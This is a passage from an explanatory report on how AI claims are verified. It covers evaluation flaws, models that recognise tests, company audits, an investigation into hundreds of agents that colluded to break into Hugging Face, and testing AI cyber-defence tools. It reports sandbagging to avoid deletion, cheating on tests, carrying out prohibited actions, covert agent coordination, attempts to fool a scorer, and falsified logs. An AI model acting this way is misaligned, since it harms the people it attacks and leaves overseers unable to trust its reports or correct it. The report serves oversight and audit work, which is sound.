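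An average score can also hide differences between scenarios. If 25 scenarios are weighted equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first problem is easier to fix, but it could be disastrous for a customer whose work resembles that scenario. The verifier should publish the results for each scenario separately.

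### How tests mislead

AISI capped the models in its May tests at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cap made results comparable but also lowered scores, as AISI acknowledges. A tester can spot this problem by raising the cap in steps. If the score is still rising at the last step, the test has not measured the model's full ability.

A model may also underperform deliberately. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, as its recorded reasoning showed. Without such a record, a tester might still suspect deliberate underperformance if a model fails easy questions but passes harder ones.

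Leaked answers, by contrast, raise a model's score. Suppose a model has seen 40 of the 100 questions in a test and gets all of those right, along with half of the rest. It scores 70% when its real level is 50%. An earlier study by CAISI, on the website of its parent agency, NIST, describes a version of this problem called "solution contamination", in which the agent finds the answer during the test, using information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Reading the transcripts can reveal this, as can checking whether the score drops on new questions. The city's verifier should check whether the vendor trained the agent on the closed claims that it plans to use as a test.

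AISI's study of cheating shows how a model's bad behaviour can make its ability score wrong. Every frontier model in the study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out anyway. When a model reaches the answer by cheating, the result is evidence of how it behaves, and possibly of a different ability, but not of its ability to do the task.

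Tests also need graders, which are now often AI models because people don't have time to read thousands of long transcripts. Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 80% of the violations but wrongly flags 2% of the runs without violations. The measured failure rate will be 2.8%, and about seven in ten flags will be false.

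Checking every flag by hand removes the false ones but doesn't find the violations the grader missed. AISI estimated how much its grader misses by testing it on cheating that people had already identified, and it presents its results as lower bounds. The verifier should also have someone read a random sample of the runs the grader passed.

Test tasks can be faulty. On one hacking test, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%, but thezvi notes that not all of them can be solved. If a third were impossible, the model would have solved 59% of the rest. Evaluators usually find impossible tasks by having a person try to solve each one first.

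### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most serious of these problems for behaviour tests because it affects the behaviour they are meant to measure. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

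A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not believe it, and may not behave differently as a result. But the figure makes a clean result harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in about 0.3% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 4.5% of those, fifteen times the rate seen in testing.

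The city's 300 clean runs would also be weaker evidence. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the sampling rule for clean runs, 12 are too few to rule out a failure rate of 22%.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that thought a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even where the rates they measured were wrong.

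A model can also do harm because it believes the situation is a test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's accident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would hurt real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that can wrongly decide it is in a simulation is dangerous in the real world. So evaluation awareness is rarely a good reason to dismiss a bad result, although it does make many good results less trustworthy.

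Testers can respond in several ways, most obviously by building more realistic tests, for instance from records of actual work. This helps, but OpenAI finds that settings which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Full realism also carries risks. AISI's test was realistic partly because the model could reach the internet, and it affected real people through that access, which AISI no longer allows as standard.

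A second response is to look inside the model. Some researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany the idea of being tested. This can reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos acting on such awareness with no trace in its written reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator use such tools to review transcripts of the model's behaviour tests, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

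That measurement is more worrying than AISI's 96%, because it covers what the model did as well as what it considered. But it depends on the judge's interpretation of signs that nobody fully understands. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the 3.1% in the sandbox test may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

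Researchers can try to find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test by suppressing the internal signs of that recognition and running the test again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when they did this, which suggests that its earlier good results depended partly on recognising tests. On another model, the technique reduced talk of being tested but had little effect on behaviour. That could mean that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, or that it still recognised the test but mentioned it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

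The remaining option is to monitor the model in real use, where it would be wrong to classify its situation as a test. This works well for common failures, but for rare catastrophes it means waiting for one to happen. The benefits office is better placed than most frontier testers because it can mix invented claims with real ones in the live queue, with a caseworker ready to stop any letter or payment. If the invented claims are realistic enough, the agent cannot tell them from real ones.

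### Reading one evaluation line by line

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, an ability test that uses a simulated company network. Two OpenAI models had broken into the network without help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises the main findings and caveats. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The test was independent because none of these organisations made the models.

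In the headline result, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every completed run. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs were completed and why any others didn't finish. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs would support a true success rate above 74%, while three in three would support only a rate above 37%.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which shows that the network wasn't trivially easy to break into. It also makes it likely that the newer models did better because of a real gain in ability rather than better test equipment.

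AISI says that it planted no route for the attackers to find. The models had to form ideas, design experiments and build their own tools, which is much stronger evidence of skill than following a planted route. But the builders had accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but the test doesn't show that the models would have got through the defences AISI intended.

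GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. This supports the claim that such an attack is cheap, at least once someone has set up the tools. The token count is about 29 times the cap in AISI's May tests, which suggests that tests with a low token cap can miss much of a model's ability.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use Astra this way. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

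The test network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A Windows feature that guards passwords was turned off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Each of these conditions makes the test less like an attack on a well-run company. However, AISI may have underestimated the models, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved their results.

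Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That is an expert's judgement, based partly on the poor security his agency commonly sees, and AISI didn't measure it. AISI's measurements support the narrower claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can take over a small, unmonitored Windows network that has a faulty router, typically in less than a day and for less than $200.

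## Auditing the company and investigating incidents

AISI's test showed that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small network, but a verifier has to examine OpenAI itself to learn how well it guards the model's weights, how many people watch the alarms at weekends, and what its own staff use the model for.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a sound test of one system can mislead people about its developer. The company may run dozens of models, and the auditor may have tested the best-behaved one. The filters or tools around the model may change after the test. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, for example when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but completes it in pieces for software that splits up the work. And a company can defend its public product well but leave its stored weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model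 without the safeguards the auditor tested.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An outsider could have tested every product OpenAI sold without testing that model.

### A compliance audit from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer, trained the model behind the city's benefits agent. Larkfield's safety framework requires it to test every model for hacking ability before public release, have a named executive approve each release, approve each employee's access to the weights individually, and review every alarm about internal use within five working days.

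The auditor and Larkfield first agree on which rules, models and dates the audit will cover. A company that wanted an easy audit would try to limit it to released products, so the auditor should insist on including the models that only staff use. The auditor should also list anything left out, with the reason, in the final report.

Next the auditor turns each rule into a criterion that two people would apply the same way. For example, "reviewing" an alarm could mean opening it or working out what caused it. The auditor chooses the meaning before seeing any records, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the better result.

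The auditor then gathers evidence, giving most weight to whatever Larkfield would find hardest to get wrong or make up. A manager's assurance that staff review alarms on time is weak evidence. The alarm system's log is better, especially if the auditor extracts it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor, like a financial auditor, draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

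Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. With no managers present, the auditor asks the people who handle alarms about particular cases, such as the last alarm that worried them. One might admit that on Friday afternoons the team closes every alarm without reading it to meet the deadline, when the log would show only that the reviews were done on time.

Larkfield released four models during the year, so the auditor checks the paperwork for all four. The company also had 4,000 alarms, which is too many to check, so the auditor draws 60 at random and finds that staff reviewed three late. The best estimate is that 5% of all reviews, or 200, were late. At 95% confidence, the true figure could be as high as 12%, or about 500.

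Sampling the alarm log can't reveal a model that nobody connected to the alarms. To find such omissions, the auditor has to start from a record that Larkfield keeps for some other purpose, and computing bills are a good choice. The auditor picks the twenty largest jobs on Larkfield's machines and asks which model each one belonged to. If any of those models is missing from Larkfield's list, it may have escaped every rule. Brundage and colleagues call this "compute accounting" and warn that it is technically hard to do well.

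A useful finding gives the rule, what happened instead, the cause and the possible consequence. Here, staff took up to nine working days to review three alarms because the only night reviewer was on leave, and an agent could have misbehaved unobserved for all that time. Larkfield's managers can then correct factual errors, and they say who will fix the problem and by when. If they disagree with the finding, the auditor keeps it and prints their objection beside it.

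Three months later the auditor returns and samples another 60 alarms from the weeks since the repair, because a note that Larkfield has hired a second night reviewer isn't enough to show that the repair worked. All 60 had been reviewed on time, which supports the claim that Larkfield now reviews fewer than 5% of its alarms late.

### Obeying a weak framework

By the following year, Larkfield obeys its framework perfectly. An adequacy assessor could still fail it on every rule.

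| Larkfield's rule | Compliance verdict | Adequacy verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test for hacking ability before public release | **Pass.** Larkfield tested all four models | **Fail.** Staff had used each model internally for months before its test |
| A named executive approves each release | **Pass.** The signatures are there | **Fail.** The executive earns a bonus for releasing on time |
| Approve each person's access to the weights | **Pass.** Every user has an approval | **Fail.** Larkfield has approved 900 of its 1,000 employees |
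| Review alarms within five working days | **Pass.** No late reviews in the sample | **Fail.** An agent can do serious harm in a weekend |

The last verdict has a real precedent. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between Saturday, July 11, and Monday, July 13. Larkfield's rule would have allowed staff who received an alarm that Saturday to wait until the following Friday.

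Unlike the compliance auditor, who began with Larkfield's rules, the adequacy assessor begins by asking how Larkfield's models could do serious damage, which safeguard would prevent it, and what would happen if that safeguard failed. The assessor then tests the most important safeguards, compares the remaining risk with a limit, and states who chose it. This work requires people who understand the technology well enough to imagine failures that the framework doesn't cover.

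It also leaves more room for disagreement. One assessor might accept a review within 24 hours, while another might insist on one within an hour. Both could be competent, so each should explain how quickly they think an agent could cause harm and what evidence would change their mind. The compliance verdict is still useful because it suggests that Larkfield would follow a better framework if it had to adopt one.

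In response to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, METR objected that the models might already have crossed a warning threshold and that the report understated how fast AI development was speeding up. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote the report and still missed both objections. They matter even though METR agreed that the risk was low, because a warning threshold is of little use if the company is late to recognise that its models have crossed it.

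### What each level of assurance supports

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all the incidents that involved frontier AI and did very serious harm.

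These audits leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. They also leave out companies that only build on somebody else's model, so they would cover Larkfield but not the city's vendor.

Auditors would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would include the hardware because a large training run needs many chips. A company that can't say how its chips were used may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding some of them.

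The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's performance, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | In three weeks, testers found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The system has abilities that are hard to draw out, or the company's practice differs from its documents |
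| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; samples of logs, full safety cases and interviews across the company | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | There are problems outside the samples, secret training runs or skilful fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Years; all models, their weights and training data, and any internal process | No training run above an agreed size went undeclared | The company has corrupted the monitoring itself, or several parties are colluding |
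| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Somebody has invented a method of evasion that no expert foresaw |

Auditors at the first two levels have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so a suspicious reader should first check whether an audit reached the third. The top level draws on the verification of arms treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

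They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level (AAL-1), $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two, but they call these figures very uncertain. They would start all frontier AI at the first level and soon move the most advanced developers to the second. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits, although they admit that some professions wouldn't call such limited work an audit.

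In January 2026 they thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for the third level and late 2027 for the fourth, but only with heavy investment. Those dates now look optimistic, given the limits on METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

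METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. The investigators read raw records that few outsiders see, but they had only days for work that would take months at the second level. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did.

OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face together. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to give three outsiders two days on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

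The agreement let the investigators ask seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal anything. OpenAI added one of these questions, about whether the test itself had contributed. It also limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

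METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. That would pay for an audit at the first level, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

METR's investigators did their best work when they checked their own evidence. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that roughly 30% could be found. METR had therefore been studying a minority of the attack, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected the transcripts.

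OpenAI invited METR back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search that METR could inspect. This time METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in its collection. It concludes that it has the agents behind "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. At 95% confidence, a sample of that size supports a figure of only just over 95%, though this is still a large improvement.

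The extra days also changed METR's findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

### What METR established and what it couldn't

METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found no agent that did so.

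The investigation also found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool an automated scorer, and not to steal the test answers, as the usual account had it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore probably not have stopped them.

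The amount of material was the greatest difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person working full-time would need about 65 years to read all 1,300. AI agents did most of the reading, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summarised an attacker's disguised request without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch the agents lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

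METR could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Those METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would be harder to find. By July 19, agents had also gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to alter the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but can't rule it out.

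Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, mostly praised the investigators and criticised the terms they worked under. One rightly pointed out that if AI models were conspiring, a method that relies on one of them to read the evidence would fail badly. Having another company's model reread a sample of the evidence would partly remedy this. Readers asked whether METR was allowed to use one, and its report doesn't make that clear.

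Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and could decline to invite METR next time. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions, but this admission supports the critic's argument. METR had better terms in its pilot with four developers earlier in the year, when the companies could decide which confidential evidence to release but, METR says, had no editorial control.

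METR's findings about the agents are fairly credible, partly because so many of them embarrass OpenAI. There is a larger gap in the evidence about the company itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's own account. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board on July 6. The next day, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments after a security scare. On July 17, Forlini reports, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

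A company audit would examine who approved the restart, what they knew and whether they broke any rule. METR's terms excluded these questions. OpenAI's own report does cover the company's response, and OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticises the report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. Forlini adds that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

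### What an air accident investigator could demand

One of the LessWrong critics wanted AI companies to give outside investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates air accidents. OpenAI's arrangement compares poorly with that standard.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site without an invitation, examine equipment and records, and compel witnesses to testify. They decide which questions to ask and how far back to look, and the manufacturer can't edit their report. Congress funds the board, recently at about $140 million a year, so it doesn't need free supplies from the company it is investigating. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final report in one to two years.

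Aviation law also protects evidence by requiring an airline to preserve the wreckage and flight recordings until the board takes charge of them. On July 6 OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, erasing its messages. This was a reasonable security measure, but it also destroyed evidence about how the agents had begun to cooperate. Agents might also try to alter their own records, so anyone investigating an AI incident would need records stored where the agents can't reach them.

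The NTSB faces some of METR's problems. It relies on manufacturers' engineers because they know the aircraft best. The difference is that these engineers work under the board's direction, and the board writes the analysis. The board also can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and because it doesn't regulate airlines, it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. A similar board for AI could ask why a licensed auditor or a government tester had missed a problem.

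Two years would be too slow for AI, since developers replace their models within months. METR published 44 days after the last date it covered, which is close to the NTSB's timing for a preliminary report, but nobody is required to write a final one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should next trace the behaviour to particular training runs, if they can, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

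Somebody would also have to decide which incidents to investigate. Air accident investigators look into serious near misses as well as crashes. A board that could investigate only after a death or injury, the threshold in the Illinois rule on reporting a loss of control, might never have examined the Hugging Face break-in.

The city can't create such a board, but its contract with the vendor can include a version of the rule about wreckage. If the agent makes a serious mistake, the vendor would have to immediately preserve the logs and the exact version of the model, and give them to an investigator whom the city chooses. The vendor should agree to this before the agent handles its first claim, because the vendor will be much less willing after four hundred families have missed a payment.

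## Checking AI used in cyber defence

A vendor's promise to preserve its logs is worth little if an intruder can get into the computers that hold them. The city's small security team works to keep intruders out, and companies now offer AI for most of that work. Some products search software for flaws and write patches to fix them. Others watch the network for signs of attack and respond, for instance by disconnecting an infected laptop.

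The claims for these tools are large. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the tools would give defenders "a much-needed edge". According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), the security company Wiz says AI helped it find the PHP flaws of October 2026, turn them into working attacks and test the patches.

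Claims about AI used in cyber defence are easier to check than most claims about AI, because an attack on a given machine usually either works or fails. It is harder to find out what a tool missed, or what its repairs broke.

### Planting flaws and counting them

To measure how much a flaw-finding tool misses, a verifier needs software whose flaws are already known. Usually, experts plant them. If the tool finds 40 of 50 planted flaws, its detection rate is 80%. The planted flaws should be new, since a model's training data may describe old ones. Some of the code should have no planted flaws, so that the verifier can measure how often the tool raises a false alarm.

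DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a very large test of this kind. Seven teams entered systems that had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers planted 63 flaws in software that hospitals and other critical services rely on. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones. The systems also had to judge 13 warnings from other tools, five of which were wrong, and lost points for inaccurate answers.

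To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and the organisers then reproduced the result. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran theirs only once discarded a correct answer.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws that nobody planted |
|---|---|---|
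| In the software | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 when DARPA announced the results; 25 by a later count |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 when DARPA announced the results; 12 by a later count |

DARPA described the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems had identified, but 43 is 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those found. DARPA also first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the detection rate from 77% to 86% although the number of flaws found did not change. These figures combine the results of all seven systems, so a customer using only one should expect lower rates.

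The widely quoted cost of $152 per task also needs care. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, and a "task" could be a reproduced flaw, a patch, a correct judgement of a warning, or a bundle linking these. The total works out at about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. That figure includes a lot of duplicated work by competing teams, but leaves out the two years they spent building their systems. It may still be a bargain, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

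Planted flaws can also be used to estimate how many real flaws remain, but the estimate is almost certainly too low. If the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 25 real ones, and real flaws were equally easy to find, the software would have contained about 29 real flaws, leaving four. But the real flaws were probably harder to find, because they had often survived earlier fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Some of the others were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which made them easier to find.

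Reliability mattered at least as much as skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the failure of two of the leading systems. Zhang and colleagues think that a system using fairly basic methods could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. Buyers should therefore test a tool on their own largest and messiest software, because a good score on other software won't show whether the tool can handle theirs.

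Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists' tools had found 83 more flaws in real software during a follow-up programme. General-purpose coding agents are now better than the winning system at writing patches.

### Whether a patch works

A good patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The simplest check is to repeat the original attack and see whether the program still crashes, and AI is already excellent by that measure. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchBench* how misleading this check can be. They gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to repair, then tested the patches against many variants of each attack. They also ran each patched program on ordinary inputs, compared its output with that of a version whose repair they had checked by hand, and ran the project's own tests.

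| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops the variants too | Keeps normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 71% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 68% | 57% |
| Atlantis, the 2025 challenge winner, with newer models | 92% | 71% | 67% | 48% |

An example from an older set of tests shows how a patch can stop an attack without fixing the underlying flaw. A flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, made one part of the program miscount the arguments in a command. Another part then read memory that it shouldn't have. The AI agent added a check where the program crashed but did not correct the miscounting. The original attack stopped working, but a similar command could still cause the same fault, and some commands that didn't crash could silently give wrong answers.

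Agents may also be recalling repairs instead of working them out. On that older set, about a quarter of their patches closely resembled those human developers had written years before. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code.

People still need to review patches that pass even a good set of automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI tools repair the challenge's planted flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% from one tool and 46% from the other failed when experts read them. Checking a patch now costs much more than writing one. The AI fees were about $120 and $222, while the experts needed roughly a week's work to check each tool's fifty-odd patches. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the challenge's organisers also checked submitted patches by hand after the contest.

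### What a proof can settle

For some code, a verifier can use mathematical proof instead of testing. Engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, such as "this program never reads memory it has already released". They then prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. No number of successful tests can give that assurance. AI can write much of the proof, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

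The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 9,000 lines, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. Their proof assumed that the processor worked as its makers described. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that steal secrets by exploiting the way processors predict which instructions to run next. The proof was still valid, but its assumption about the hardware didn't cover this kind of leak.

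A proof also can't show that the specification is right. A payment program could be proven never to misuse memory and still pay the wrong person, or a thief with the right password. For old software, it may be hard even to agree on a specification, because thousands of websites depend on its quirks. A proof about the code an AI agent writes doesn't cover what the agent will do next. For the city, proofs make most sense for small, critical pieces of software, such as the gate that controls which machines the agent may access.

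### Rehearsed attacks and false alarms

Tools that watch and respond need to be tested against an active opponent. The verifier copies part of the city's systems into a closed practice network, gives the AI defender its normal powers and has skilled attackers try to break in. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 was similar, but with machines on both sides. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes how automated systems in the challenge found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs inside a controlled testbed.

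The verifier should record how long the defender takes to notice an attack, how far the attackers get, and whether the city's services keep running. If the score ignored services, a defender could get a perfect score by disconnecting every system. The verifier should also test the defender on days without attacks, since these make up most of a network monitor's operation.

In a hypothetical example, a city's monitor examines 10 million network events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. The city can adjust the monitor's sensitivity and has two people who can together check about 200 alarms a day.

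| Setting | Attack events flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real | Attack events staff can expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 99%; false-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Detects 90%; false-alarm rate 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| Detects 70%; false-alarm rate 1 in a million | 7 | 10 | 41% | 7 |

If *b* is the share of events that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here *b* is one in a million, so even a very low *f* makes most alarms false. At the first setting, the city would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to check every alarm at five minutes each. The city's staff would see far more of the attack with the monitor that detects 70%, even though the seller could truthfully advertise 99% detection for the other.

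The last column assumes that staff pick alarms at random. A monitor that ranks its alarms well would do better, and an attack usually causes several events, so catching one may be enough. The city can measure this by replaying a month of its own traffic with a few rehearsed attacks mixed in. It can ask for the number of false alarms per day as well as the detection rate.

Defenders faced a similar problem in October 2026, when two patterns were circulating as signs of the new PHP attack. *PHP2Shell*, by the internet company Fastly, reports that in an hour of traffic, 98.6% of the matches for one pattern and 99.9% for the other came from an older, unrelated attack. Those matches were still hostile, so blocking them did no harm, but anyone counting them would have greatly exaggerated the scale of the new attack. Fastly could tell the two attacks apart partly because it had measured the second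 pattern the day before the flaws became public, when the older attack already accounted for nearly all the matches.

### Secret results

An input that proves a flaw exists is often the first half of an attack, so a test of defensive skill also measures offensive skill. The security company Hacktron tested how quickly AI could adapt the PHP attack to a new target. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the leading closed models managed it within hours, while the freely downloadable ones Hacktron tried did not. Defenders can use this result to decide how fast to patch, but attackers can also use it to choose a model.

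Rep. Andy Ogles told a House hearing that the executive order of June 2026 directed officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber abilities (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If officials classify the scores as well as the methods, a city choosing between two defensive tools won't learn which did better.

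Testers have good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but much less reason to withhold a detection rate, the number of runs or the tester's name. Secrecy can also be temporary. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, keep details of the real flaws private until the software's maintainers release a repair or a standard 90 days have passed. In the meantime, a tester can publish a digital fingerprint of the full report so readers can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

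The test material also has to stay secret if anyone wants to reuse it. DARPA promised to publish the challenge's planted flaws, which is good for research, but a high score on those 63 flaws will be weaker evidence of a system's ability each year.

### A defender with the keys

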